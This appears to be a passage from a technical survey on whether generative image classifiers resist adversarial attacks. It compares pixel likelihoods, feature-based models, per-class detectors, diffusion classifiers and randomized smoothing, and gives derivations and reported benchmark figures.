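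A 2026 study of ordinary classifiers is consistent with this. Salvatore and colleagues estimated the dimension of the region that a network confidently assigns to a class, using a measure that counts the main directions of variation. The estimate was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A region with so many dimensions passes close to almost every image. In a simplified model where the region is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid, the expected squared distance to it from a random image falls from about 500 for small $d$ to about 50 when $d$ reaches 3,072.

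Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy, and the most robust ones had regions of about 250 dimensions. None of the networks had been trained to reduce this number, so the lower dimension could be a result of robustness rather than its cause. The networks were also discriminative, and the measurement concerns the region a classifier accepts, not the size of a latent space. A small code also has drawbacks on photographs. ABS, which uses short codes, labelled barely half of CIFAR-10 correctly even without an attack.

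## Do alternative pixel likelihoods improve robustness?

If small scales make generative classifiers fragile, a different pixel likelihood should make them harder to fool. In theory, some changes do help. There is much less experimental evidence, because most work on new pixel likelihoods measured how well they fit clean images. The methods that clearly improved accuracy on attacked photographs did so through other changes, either modelling the features of a trained network instead of pixels or training on attacked images.

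### Keeping the scale from shrinking

The simplest change is to put a lower limit on the scale, or to use one scale for all pixels. Some models already have a limit, but only to keep training stable. Barron adds $10^{-8}$ to every learned scale so that the likelihood can't grow without bound as a scale approaches zero. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, this limit is about 0.000003 brightness levels, which is far too small to hinder an attack.

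How large would a useful limit be? Suppose that two classes share a Gaussian scale $s_i$ for each pixel value $i$, that their predictions differ by $\Delta_i$ and stay fixed, and that the image matches class $a$'s predictions on average. The log-ratio of the clean image is then about $\sum_i\Delta_i^2/2s_i^2$. An attacker who moves every value by $t$ in the direction that favours class $b$ lowers it by $t\sum_i|\Delta_i|/s_i^2$. The label flips when

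$$t=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,|\Delta_i|/2}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{|\Delta_i|}{s_i^2}$$

The required change is a weighted average of half the gap between the two predictions. Smooth areas have small scales and so large weights. If the classes hardly differ there, these areas lower the average.

An example image has 500 pixel values of sky and 500 of a textured animal. In the sky, the two predictions differ by half a brightness level, and the typical error is also half a level. On the animal, both are 20 levels. The last column shows how much worse the fit is than with the best learned scales, averaged over all 1,000 values.

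| Scale in the sky and on the animal | Change that flips the label | Loss in bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Learned separately: 0.5 and 20 levels | 0.5 levels | 0 |
| Lower limit of 2 levels | 3.0 levels | 0.7 |
| Lower limit of 5 levels | 7.2 levels | 1.3 |
| One shared scale, 14 levels | 9.8 levels | 2.2 |

A limit of 5 levels brings the required change close to the usual budget of 8. But it worsens the likelihood by 1.3 bits per dimension, about ten times the best model's lead over PixelCNN++ in Li and Kluger's comparison, so anyone who selects models by likelihood would reject it.

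Under these assumptions, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that a shared scale is the best possible choice against L2 attacks. The smallest perturbation that flips the label is then half the Euclidean distance between the two predictions. With brightness from 0 to 1, that distance is 0.88 in the example, compared with 0.04 for the separately learned scales.

The same formula shows that no choice of scale can raise the required L-infinity change above half the largest gap between the class predictions, because a weighted average never exceeds its largest term. The 20-level gap on the animal was generous, since a powerful image model may predict almost the same pixels whatever the label. If it does, limiting the scale achieves little.

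ABS and deep Bayes have fixed scales, and both beat ordinary networks in some of their adversarial tests. That fits the calculation, but neither group attacked a version with learned scales for comparison. Rybkin and colleagues compared shared and separate scales, but not under attack.

### Heavier tails

Barron proposed a family of distributions in which a single parameter controls the tails:

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{c\,Z(\alpha)}\exp\left(-\frac{|\alpha-2|}{\alpha}\left[\left(\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{c^2\,|\alpha-2|}+1\right)^{\alpha/2}-1\right]\right)$$

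Here $c$ is the scale, $\alpha$ is the shape, and $Z(\alpha)$ normalizes the distribution, which approaches a Gaussian as $\alpha\to2$ and a Cauchy as $\alpha\to0$. For $\alpha\le1$, one pixel value can contribute at most $|\Delta|/c$ nats to the class log-ratio.

He tested the family in variational autoencoders for photographs of faces, with $c$ and $\alpha$ learned for each output value. He also tried replacing the pixels with frequency components, as in the JPEG format, or with wavelets, which describe an image through its contrasts at different positions and sizes. The table gives the ELBO on held-out images (higher is better).

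| Representation | Gaussian | Cauchy | Student-t | Barron's family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 8,662 | 9,602 | 10,177 | 10,240 |
| Frequencies | 31,837 | 31,295 | 32,804 | 32,806 |
| Wavelets | 31,505 | 35,779 | 36,373 | 36,316 |

Adjustable tails improved the fit every time, but the choice of representation mattered far more. Wavelets might also help a classifier, since a shadow would change only a few coefficients instead of every pixel it covers. But fine-scale wavelet coefficients are nearly zero in smooth areas, so their learned scales are probably tiny. An attacker could exploit that with fine patterns.

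Barron did not attack any of these models, and they have no classes. His other three experiments estimate depth from photographs, align sets of 3D points and group data into clusters. Barron calls his loss "robust" in the older statistical sense that a few wildly wrong data points don't spoil the result. This doesn't imply robustness to attacks, because an attacker doesn't need to make any pixel wildly wrong.

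Two details make it harder still to apply these results to attacks. The scale of each output value is the same for every image, so the model can't give a clear sky a smaller scale than a crowd in the same position. The experiment therefore leaves out the main way smooth regions become fragile. Training also chooses the shape of the tails only to fit the data. The learned values of $\alpha$ ranged from 0 to about 2.5, and above 2 the influence of an error grows faster than the error, so large deviations count even more than under a Gaussian.

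Heavy tails do little against small changes, which are enough for an attack in smooth regions. Suppose 500 smooth pixel values have a scale of half a level, and the two classes' predictions differ by a tenth of a level. The table gives the class log-ratio in nats, with distances measured from the midpoint of the two predictions.

| Pixel likelihood | Clean image, on average | All values 1 level away | All values 8 levels away |
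|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 10 | −200 | −1,600 |
| Student-t, $\nu=3$ | 6.7 | −114 | −25 |

Under the Student-t, an attacker's best result is about −115 nats, which takes a change of roughly one level. That is an improvement over −1,600, but it is still 17 times the evidence from the clean region. A one-step attack that uses the whole budget of 8 levels would overshoot and make the Student-t classifier look much more robust than it is.

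Researchers have built classifiers with logistic outputs but have published results only for clean images. Fetaya and colleagues reported only accuracy and bits per dimension for their PixelCNN++ with one logistic per class. Li and colleagues mention a class-conditional PixelCNN++ that labels 72.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with under 50% for two of their own models with squared error, but they give no attack results for it. Its networks were also much deeper, so the pixel likelihood may have little to do with the difference in accuracy. The evidence for the continuous Bernoulli and for the Student-t autoencoder of Takahashi and colleagues is also about fit rather than robustness. The closest thing to a comparison under attack is the binarized version of ABS, which discards small brightness differences and works only because digits are nearly black and white.

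### Changing the distribution over latent variables

Fetaya and colleagues tried heavier-tailed distributions in a flow-based classifier, but over the latent variables $z$ rather than the pixels. They wanted a better trade-off between accuracy and likelihood. Laplace and Cauchy distributions made no significant difference, and mixing either one with a Gaussian that had the same centre didn't help. They reported no attack results for these versions.

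This result is almost no evidence about pixel likelihoods. In a flow that only rescales each pixel value, $z_i=k_ix_i$, a Laplace distribution with scale 1 over $z_i$ would be equivalent to a Laplace distribution with scale $1/k_i$ over the pixel value. But their flow is a version of Glow with up to 64 blocks, each of which rescales and shifts half of the values by amounts computed from the other half. A coordinate of $z$ therefore depends on many pixels, and a small change to one pixel can move many coordinates a long way. Heavy tails limit how much each coordinate adds to the log-ratio, but they don't limit how far a pixel change moves the coordinates. The determinant term also still rewards stretching in smooth regions, whatever the distribution over $z$.

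They also tried a form of label smoothing. In this version, an image labelled $y$ comes from the Gaussian of class $y$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and otherwise from the Gaussian of a random other class. With $C$ classes, the log-ratio between any two of them can then never exceed

$$\log\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(C-1)}{\varepsilon}$$

For ten classes and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is 6.8 nats. But if the Gaussians stay the same, this limits confidence as temperature scaling does, without changing any label or the smallest perturbation that flips it. Label smoothing could improve robustness only by changing what the model learns, and Fetaya and colleagues list label smoothing among their negative results.

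In *β-Variational Classifiers Under Attack*, Maggipinto, Terzi and Susto (2020) limited how much information the latent code can carry. They attacked models of handwritten digits and clothes with projected gradient descent and found no clear relation between the code's capacity and robustness. Their models predict the label from the code with a separate small network, so the pixel likelihood affects the label only through training. When an attack made a model classify a 0 as a 6, the decoder tended to draw something like a 6 too, so the reconstruction error was useful for detecting attacks, at least when the attacker didn't try to keep it low.

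### Modelling features instead of pixels

Li and colleagues got their better results on photographs when they replaced the image $x$ with $\phi(x)$, its features in VGG16, a standard discriminative classifier with 93.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The generative classifier models $p(\phi(x)\mid y)$, again with squared error. This amounts to a perceptual loss, which treats two images as similar if a network computes similar features for them. Distances between features agree better with human judgements of similarity than pixel distances do.

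The features came from either the ninth convolutional layer, in the middle of the network, or the first fully connected layer, near its end. All the resulting models labelled 88% to 94% of clean images correctly, which also solved the accuracy problem that had limited deep Bayes to airplanes and frogs. The table gives accuracy on all ten classes under PGD and its variant with momentum. A budget of 0.01 is about 2.6 brightness levels. DBX is the discriminative model with a bottleneck.

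| Model | Features | PGD, 0.01 | Momentum, 0.01 | PGD, 0.05 | Momentum, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | – | 18.8% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DBX | late | 23.4% | 17.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DBX | middle | 24.0% | 19.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| GBZ | late | 37.7% | 24.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GBZ | middle | 61.1% | 57.6% | 24.2% | 29.1% |
| GBY | late | 31.2% | 33.0% | 2.6% | 11.8% |
| GBY | middle | 66.5% | 39.1% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

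The generative models did much better than VGG16 at the small budget, especially with features from the middle layer. DBX serves as a control because it uses the same features and also draws random codes. It gained little, and the choice of layer made almost no difference to it. So the gain seems to come from modelling the features, not just from adding a random bottleneck.

It is less clear how much of the gain is real. Adding momentum to PGD reduced GBY's accuracy with middle-layer features from 66.5% to 39.1%, so plain PGD had been missing many adversarial examples. The attacks' step size of 0.01 equals the smallest budget, so a single step could move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the allowed range. Smaller steps might well find more errors. GBZ, the strongest model at the larger budget, has the same structure as the digit classifier whose accuracy Tramèr and colleagues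 reduced to below 5% by attacking its label term.

Does the feature network bring back the weakness of discriminative classifiers? To a large extent it must. If the predicted features stay fixed, a small perturbation $\delta$ changes the log-ratio by about

$$\frac{\Delta_\phi^{\top}J\,\delta}{s^2}$$

where $\Delta_\phi$ is the difference between the features predicted for the two classes and $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\phi$. Nothing in the generative part limits $J$. VGG16's own accuracy under attack shows that tiny changes to the image can move its features far enough to change the label. If an attacker can give a cat picture the features of a dog, no classifier that receives only those features can tell the difference.

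The middle layer probably worked better because its features still describe much of the image. By the last layers, the network has discarded much of the information it doesn't need to separate the classes, so an attacker has less to imitate. But middle-layer features also leave some information out, which weakens the original argument for generative classifiers, that a model of the whole image can't ignore any of it. Li and colleagues doubt that the combined model resists all attacks, since an attacker might find a slightly altered image that is also close to the wrong class in feature space.

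Detection improved as well. At a budget of 0.05, the rule that checks the likelihood under the predicted label caught 97% of successful PGD attacks on GBZ with middle-layer features, compared with 17% for the pixel version on airplanes and frogs. But these attacks weren't designed to evade the detector, and Fetaya and colleagues have shown that such results can quickly collapse when attacks are.

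### One detector per class

Another approach gives up on probabilities that sum to 1. Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, train a separate detector for each class $k$. Each one learns to accept clean images of its own class and to reject images of other classes, even after an attacker has altered them to look acceptable. In the version that *Generative Robust Classification* uses, the detector maximizes

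$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_k}[\log D_k(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\setminus k}}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\log\big(1-D_k(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

where $p_k$ is the distribution of images of class $k$, $p_{\setminus k}$ is that of all other images, and $D_k$ is the softmax-like sigmoid of a score $d_k(x)$. The classifier picks the class with the highest score. Both papers interpret $e^{d_k(x)}$ as a density without its normalizing constant, so $d_a-d_b$ is the class log-ratio up to an unknown constant. In practice the constants hardly matter: when *Generative Robust Classification* learned them, they were all smaller than 0.07, and accuracy rose only from 88.12% to 88.15%.

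These models have no pixel likelihood and hence no scale to shrink in smooth regions. Training also directly limits how much an attacker can raise the score of a wrong class. But it is debatable how generative they are. For a fixed distribution $p'$ of attacked images, the best possible score is

$$d_k(x)=\log\frac{p_k(x)}{p'(x)}$$

which compares class $k$ with altered images of other classes and isn't a density of class $k$ alone. If the attacks are removed by setting $\epsilon=0$, the objective just trains each detector to tell its class from the rest, as an ordinary discriminative classifier would.

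On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues compared their classifier with a well-known adversarially trained network that had 87.4% clean accuracy and 46.9% accuracy under attack at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The two made similar numbers of errors under attack, but Yin and colleagues' detectors can also reject an image, which doesn't count as an error. Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented this method and twelve other defences with improved attacks. According to *Generative Robust Classification*, Yin and colleagues' classifier was ten times as large as the network it competed with and performed much worse.

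*Generative Robust Classification*, the 2022 follow-up, used smaller detectors and got better results. The table compares them with the score-based classifier of Zimmermann and colleagues, which was trained on clean images by maximum likelihood. All three were tested on CIFAR-10 against attacks with an L2 budget of 0.5.

| Classifier | Trained on attacked images? | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
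| One detector per class | yes | 88.12% | 72.27% |
| Discriminative network | yes | 90.83% | 70.17% |
| Score-based classifier | no | 95.04% | 0% (216 images) |

Both classifiers with adversarial training kept at least 70% accuracy, while the one without it fell to 0%. The detectors and the discriminative network differ by only 2.1 percentage points, so nearly all of the robustness seems to come from adversarial training.

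Even those 2.1 points are hard to attribute to the generative form. The detectors were trained with a perturbation budget of 0.3 and the discriminative network with 0.5. The detectors' training was also stopped at the point that worked best on the test set, which inflates their result. The attacks differed too. The attack on the detectors maximized a wrong class's score without trying to lower the correct class's score. Maximizing the difference between the two could succeed more often.

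The generative form may have other benefits. When the researchers altered random images until each classifier became confident, the detectors produced more realistic pictures, with a Fréchet Inception Distance of 50 versus 62 (lower is better). The detectors' lead under attack also grew as the budget increased. However, the method needs a separate detector for every class, so it scales badly to problems with many classes.

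### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests the question directly by varying only the pixel likelihood and then attacking the classifier. Barron compared several distributions within one architecture, but without classes or attacks. Li and colleagues attacked classifiers on pixels and on features, but used squared error for both. Fetaya and colleagues changed the output of PixelCNN++ and the latent distribution of a flow, but attacked neither version.

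A class-conditional PixelCNN++ would suit it well, because its log-likelihood is exact, it draws no random codes, and its class log-ratio is a sum over pixels. Only the output layer would change between versions:

- a Gaussian with learned scales, without a lower limit and with limits of 2 and 5 levels
- a Gaussian with one shared scale
- Laplace, logistic and Student-t distributions with learned scales
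- the usual mixture of logistics
- a 256-way categorical distribution, which has no scale at all

Each version should assign probabilities to whole-number pixel values, so that their scores in bits per dimension are comparable.

The versions also need similar clean accuracy, since a classifier that labels only 60% of clean images correctly can't reach 70% under attack. Adjusting the weight of an added classification loss would bring their accuracies closer together. But a large weight makes the model partly discriminative, so the experiment should also include versions that learn from likelihood alone. Several training runs of each version would show how much the results vary by chance.

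The attacks are the hardest part to get right. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) observes that most papers proposing defences are quickly refuted, largely because evaluation is difficult. It recommends adaptive attacks, designed with full knowledge of the finished defence, and suggests running many attacks and counting the most successful one for each image. Standard tools aren't enough. Tramèr and colleagues completely broke two defences against which AutoAttack, a leading automated attack, only partly succeeded. They advise keeping adaptive attacks as simple as possible, because every extra component can hide the reason for a failure.

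A simple attack would follow the gradient of the class log-ratio, which avoids the vanishing gradients of a saturated softmax. It would target each wrong class in turn and take steps much smaller than the budget, to avoid overshooting the range where a Student-t is most sensitive. The boundary attack would check the results without using gradients. Testing budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixel levels would separate sensitivity to small changes from the effect of the tails.

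To find where an attack changes the log-ratio most, one would sort the pixels by the local contrast of the clean image and record each pixel's contribution before and after the attack. Scoring the attacked pixels against the predictions for the clean image would isolate the direct effect of the pixel likelihood. The rest of the change would come from changes in the network's predictions. Restricting some attacks to smooth pixels and others to an equal number of textured pixels would test whether the classifier is easier to fool in smooth regions.

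If small scales cause the wrong labels, a lower limit on the scale should raise robust accuracy. Without that limit, most of the change in the log-ratio should come from smooth pixels. If tails matter, the Student-t should beat the Gaussian at 8 levels but have little advantage at 1. If every version, including the categorical one, fails in the same way and most of the damage comes from changed predictions, the pixel likelihood isn't the main problem.

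## Do diffusion and token-based classifiers avoid the weakness?

Diffusion classifiers avoid part of the weakness. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports that a plain diffusion classifier kept 36% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255. The score-based classifier of Zimmermann and colleagues fell to 0% at the same budget. Another version of the diffusion classifier, which votes over many noisy copies of an image, has guaranteed robustness to small L2 changes. Token-based classifiers model learned image codes instead of pixels and run much faster, but their developers tested them on unusual and corrupted images, not on attacks.

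### How a diffusion classifier scores a class

For each class $y$, the classifier works as follows:

1. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma_t$ to the image $x_0$, which gives $x_t=x_0+\sigma_t\epsilon$.
2. The network $h_\theta$ receives the noisy image, the noise level and the class, and predicts the clean image.
3. The classifier computes the squared error of this prediction and multiplies it by a weight $w_t$.
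4. It repeats this at many noise levels, from barely visible to overwhelming, and adds up the results.

The class with the smallest total wins. (Section 1 described the same method in terms of predicting the noise, which is equivalent, since subtracting the noise from $x_t$ gives the clean image.) With the right weights, the total is an ELBO:

$$\log p(x_0\mid y)\;\ge\;-\sum_t w_t\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\|h_\theta(x_t,\sigma_t,y)-x_0\|^2+C$$

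The weights come from the way a diffusion model generates images. It removes noise in many small steps, and each step draws from a Gaussian. In the version that Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) analyse in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, the network supplies only the mean of this Gaussian. The noise schedule fixes its variance. The ELBO compares each step with the ideal step towards the real $x_0$, which has the same variance, so the KL divergence between them is just a scaled squared error:

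$$\frac12\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}-\frac{1}{\sigma_{t+1}^2}\right)\|h_\theta-x_0\|^2$$

A diffusion model of this kind gives every pixel the same weight. Unlike a PixelCNN++, it cannot output a tiny scale for a patch of sky.

### Does the fixed variance protect uniform regions?

This looks like a good reason to expect robustness, but the sum over noise levels can produce a small scale again. Suppose that the pixel values in a uniform region vary around $\mu$ with standard deviation $s$. The best prediction of a clean pixel from a noisy one is then $\mu+\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}(x_t-\mu)$. If an attacker moves a pixel from $\mu$ to $\mu+\delta$, the expected squared error at noise level $\sigma$ rises by $\delta^2\sigma^4/(s^2+\sigma^2)^2$. For closely spaced noise levels the ELBO weight becomes $d\sigma/\sigma^3$, and adding up all levels above a smallest one, $\sigma_{\min}$, gives

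$$\int_{\sigma_{\min}}^{\infty}\frac{\delta^2\sigma^4}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^2}\,\frac{d\sigma}{\sigma^3}=\frac{\delta^2}{2(s^2+\sigma_{\min}^2)}$$

This is exactly the penalty of a Gaussian with scale $\sqrt{s^2+\sigma_{\min}^2}$. If $s$ is half a brightness level and the noise levels go down almost to zero, the penalty for moving a pixel by 8 brightness levels is 128 nats, the same as under a Gaussian with a learned scale. If the smallest noise level is 5 brightness levels, the penalty is 1.3 nats. Leaving out the faintest noise levels therefore gives protection, like the lower limit on the scale in the previous section, but the fixed variance by itself does not.

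Diffusion classifiers that work well give little weight to errors at faint noise levels. The ELBO weight grows like $1/\sigma^3$ as the noise fades, but the training weight of EDM, the diffusion model in both papers, shrinks to zero. On 512 clean CIFAR-10 images, Chen, Dong and colleagues measured 94.92% accuracy with EDM's training weights, 85.76% with equal weights and 44.53% with the true ELBO weights. They conclude that the classifier should use the weights the network was trained with. It is also possible that errors at faint noise levels mostly concern pixel detail that has little to do with the class.

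They compared these weights only on clean images, so the effect of the weighting on robustness is untested. The closest test is a side experiment in the 2023 paper, in which the researchers trained a diffusion network to minimize classification loss while still scoring each class by its squared denoising error. It labelled 82.48% of test images correctly but had 0% robust accuracy, so this scoring method alone doesn't make a classifier robust. The researchers suspect that learning to remove noise forces a network to use sturdier features, which this network no longer needed.

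### Searching for a more probable image first

The full method of the 2023 paper, called the robust diffusion classifier, starts by searching within 8/255 of the input for an image with a higher likelihood under the diffusion model. This is meant to move an attacked image out of a region where the model's density is inaccurate before it is classified. The search uses no label and takes five gradient steps, each based on one random noise level and one random draw of noise.

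Chen, Dong and colleagues attacked 512 CIFAR-10 test images with AutoAttack and another attack that warps the image slightly. The table compares their classifiers with two adversarially trained networks that also learned from diffusion-generated images. The L2 budget is 0.5, and the times are for one image on one graphics processor.

| Classifier | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | Warping | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
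| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% | 0.01 |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 5.08% | 0.01 |
| Score-based classifier | 95.04% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15.78 |
| Search, then ordinary network | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% | 87.50% | 0.10 |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% | 9.76 |
| Robust diffusion classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% | 1.43 |

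(The last row is faster than the one above it because it uses a modified network that predicts the noise for all ten classes in one pass.)

The robust diffusion classifier beats adversarial training by 4.77 points under L-infinity attacks, but each figure comes from 512 images and has a margin of error of almost four points. The network trained against L2 attacks still does better under those attacks. The diffusion classifier's main advantage is that it does well against all three attacks without having trained on any of them.

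The warping result for the plain diffusion classifier is odd because its accuracy under attack equals its clean accuracy. The attack apparently failed on every image, although it reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks to 5% or less. Heavy noise may hide small warps, or the attack may be relying on a useless gradient. Raising the limit on the warping until the attack succeeds would help distinguish between these explanations.

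The search is the hardest part to attack. Differentiating through it requires second derivatives, and doing so for five steps took too much memory. The main attack therefore computes the gradient as if the search left the image unchanged. With a single search step, the exact gradient left accuracy at 69.53% and this shortcut left it at 69.92%, which supports using the shortcut for one step but is weaker evidence for five. The researchers also tried including the likelihood in the attacker's objective, so that the search would have little left to improve, but this left accuracy at 77.54%. A third attack tried to copy the class scores of an image from another class. It was probably ineffective, since it left accuracy at 90.04%, slightly above the clean figure.

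Robustness also depends heavily on randomness in the search. Averaging over all noise levels at each step, instead of picking one at random, made the search a more accurate version of the same method. But with an ordinary network after it, accuracy under attack fell from 71.68% to 2.34%. The researchers argue that the random version smooths out small peaks in the likelihood. It may also make the attacker's gradient less useful. The full classifier, which uses the original ten-pass network, depends less on randomness. Its accuracy under attack was 80.07% with the random search and 73.24% with the averaged one.

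The 73.24% is still surprising because the averaged search reached 2.34% with an ordinary network, and the diffusion classifier reached 35.94% without any search. Most of the robustness would have to come from combining the two, and the exact-gradient attack could test that combination only for a single step.

The plain diffusion classifier's 35.94% accuracy under L-infinity attacks is easier to believe. AutoAttack can follow its gradients directly, and random noise barely affects them: repeated gradients for the same image had a cosine similarity of about 98%. The gradients were also a normal size for a robust network. The network trained on classification loss fell to 0% accuracy, which shows that such attacks can succeed against this kind of scoring.

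### An ideal diffusion classifier

Chen, Dong and colleagues also worked out how a diffusion classifier would behave if its denoising error were as small as possible on a given set of images. Its prediction of the clean image becomes a weighted average of the stored images of class $y$, with the most weight on those closest to the noisy input. The score for class $y$ is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\Big\|\sum_{i\in y}s_i\,(x-x^{(i)})\Big\|^2\right]$$

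where $s_i$ is the weight of stored image $x^{(i)}$ and $\alpha_t$ describes how much of the original signal remains. In effect, this is a soft nearest-neighbour classifier. It had 100% robust accuracy, which they take as support for the idea that accurate density estimation makes classification robust.

But the stored images included the test set. A test image altered by 8/255 is still very close to its own stored copy, which has the correct label, so the classifier can hardly fail. We can therefore learn little from this result about a density model that has to classify new photographs.

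### Why did the score-based classifier do so much worse?

The score-based classifier and the plain diffusion classifier both learn to remove noise, and both label about 94% of clean images correctly. Under L2 attacks, the score-based classifier has 0% accuracy and the plain diffusion classifier has 77%. The search can't explain this gap, because the plain diffusion classifier doesn't use it. A weak attack on the score-based classifier can't explain it either, since weak attacks make a model look more robust. If attack strength contributes to the gap, the diffusion classifier's figures are too high.

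The two classifiers also weight noise levels differently, which is a more interesting possible explanation for the difference in robustness. The score-based classifier was built to compute an exact likelihood, which includes the fine pixel detail visible only at low noise levels. The diffusion classifier uses a sum that gives this detail less weight, so its result is far from the true likelihood. Reducing the weight makes the classifier a worse density model, but the calculation above for uniform regions predicts that it should also make the classifier more robust.

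Using an ELBO instead of an exact likelihood probably matters less in itself. For an ideal denoiser with closely spaced noise levels, the ELBO with its true weights matches the exact likelihood. With a learned denoiser, the gap between the two can vary by class, but it doesn't necessarily favour the correct class.

The two classifiers also use different networks and were trained differently, so this comparison can't settle whether the explanation is right. A direct test would attack one trained diffusion model several times, gradually adding back the faint noise levels. If the explanation is right, robust accuracy should fall faster than clean accuracy. The test would also require retraining the model with each set of noise-level weights, because a mismatch between the weights used in training and in classification lowers accuracy by itself.

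### A provable limit on how fast the label can change

The 2024 paper proves a limit on how fast a diffusion classifier's output can change as its input changes. The limit is a Lipschitz constant $L$, which means that moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the output by at most $Ld$. Ordinary networks have no useful limit of this kind. A diffusion classifier has one because it averages its error over copies of the image with Gaussian noise added. If two images are much closer together than the noise is wide, their noisy copies have almost the same distribution, so their average errors must be close.

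Chen, Dong and colleagues turn this into a bound on the class probability $p_y$. With $D$ pixel values between 0 and 1, $T$ noise levels, and network predictions that also stay between 0 and 1,

$$|p_y(x+\delta)-p_y(x)|\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\left(\sqrt{\frac2\pi}+\frac{2}{\sqrt D}\right)\frac1T\sum_{t}\frac{w_t}{\sigma_t}\;\|\delta\|_2$$

Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of the predicted class and $p_B$ an upper bound on that of every other class. In the worst case one falls and the other rises at the maximum rate, so the label can't change within an L2 distance of

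$$R=\frac{\sqrt2\,T\,(p_A-p_B)}{\left(2/\sqrt D+\sqrt{2/\pi}\right)\sum_t w_t/\sigma_t}$$

The theorem is about a classifier that divides its scores by $DT$ before the softmax, which leaves the probabilities almost equal. Dividing a lead of 15 nats by $D$ alone (3,072 pixel values) reduces it to 0.005. If the other nine classes on CIFAR-10 are tied, the top class then gets a probability of 10.045% and each of the others 9.995%. With the classifier's original weights, this gap of 0.0005 gives an $R$ of 0.0002, whereas $R$ would be 0.39 if $p_A$ were 1 and $p_B$ were 0.

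The divisor changes the maximum radius but not any label. Dividing the scores by another factor of ten would raise the maximum from 0.39 to 3.9, but it would also shrink a small probability gap about tenfold, so the actual radius would hardly change. Without the division by $D$, the gap could approach 1, but the maximum radius would be only 0.0001. The value 0.39 therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of units. For the same reason, it means little that the Lipschitz constant stays small as images get larger.

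In their experiments, the researchers avoid the problem by applying the bound to the scores instead of the probabilities. The divisor then cancels, because the correct class's lead over the best wrong class and the maximum rate of change of that lead both scale with it. If all the weight is on one noise level $\sigma$, the guaranteed radius for a CIFAR-10 image is about $0.6\,\sigma$ times the difference in mean squared error between the best wrong class and the correct one. For example, a difference of 0.001 at $\sigma=0.5$ gives a radius of about 0.0003.

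The average certified radius with the original weights was 0.0002, which is less than changing one pixel value by a tenth of a brightness level. Equal weights raised it to 0.009, and removing all noise levels up to 0.5 raised it to 0.156, which is equivalent to changing every pixel value by 0.7 of a brightness level. The 0.156 figure appears alongside the maximum of 0.39 in the paper's main text, but the two belong to classifiers with different weights.

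This improvement is consistent with faint noise levels being the fragile part, since they contribute most to the sum of $w_t/\sigma_t$. It doesn't prove that they are, because the radius is only a lower bound on the actual robustness. Chen, Dong and colleagues warn that the actual robustness could even fall when the classifier relies on heavily noised images.

### What randomized smoothing adds

Randomized smoothing gives much larger guarantees, and it works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image thousands of times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common label. If the winning label's share of the votes is at least $p_A$ and every other label's share is at most $p_B$, the result can't change within an L2 distance of

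$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With $\sigma=0.25$ and a single rival, winning 84% of the votes guarantees a radius of about 0.25, winning 97.7% guarantees 0.5, and winning 99.87% guarantees 0.75. The shares are estimates from a sample of votes, so the guarantee holds with high statistical confidence rather than certainty.

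Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are shares of votes, not softmax probabilities. Dividing the scores by a constant doesn't change any vote, so this formula avoids the problem with the previous one.

The guarantee comes from the voting. The generative model has to label very noisy images accurately, which an ordinary diffusion classifier is not designed to do. Chen, Dong and colleagues therefore built noised diffusion classifiers, which estimate $p(x_\tau\mid y)$ for an image that already contains noise of level $\tau$. One version uses an ELBO for the noisy image that includes only noise levels above $\tau$. The more successful version first denoises the image without using a class, then adds noise to the input at higher levels and picks the class for which the network's predictions are closest to the first denoised image.

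On 512 CIFAR-10 images, this second version had 91.2% accuracy on clean images and certified accuracies of 82.2% at an L2 radius of 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75. The best earlier method, which used additional training images, had 76.6%, 64.6% and 50.4% at the same radii. Without the new derivation, denoising each noisy copy and giving the result to a standard diffusion classifier had a certified accuracy of only 68.8% at 0.25.

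The 70.7% is much stronger evidence than an attack result because, apart from a small statistical error, no future attack can reduce it. It shows that a generative classifier of photographs can be robust at an L2 budget where the score-based classifier failed completely. But the guarantee covers much less under L-infinity, because an L2 radius of 0.5 covers a change of only 2.3 brightness levels in every pixel value, and the usual budget is 8.

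Smoothing also removes the problem of tiny scales. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 (about 64 brightness levels) leaves no region uniform, so no accurate model of the noisy pixels can have a scale below 64 levels. This minimum is far higher than the limits of 2 and 5 levels considered in the previous section, but here the classifier remains accurate because the diffusion model has learned to interpret noisy images.

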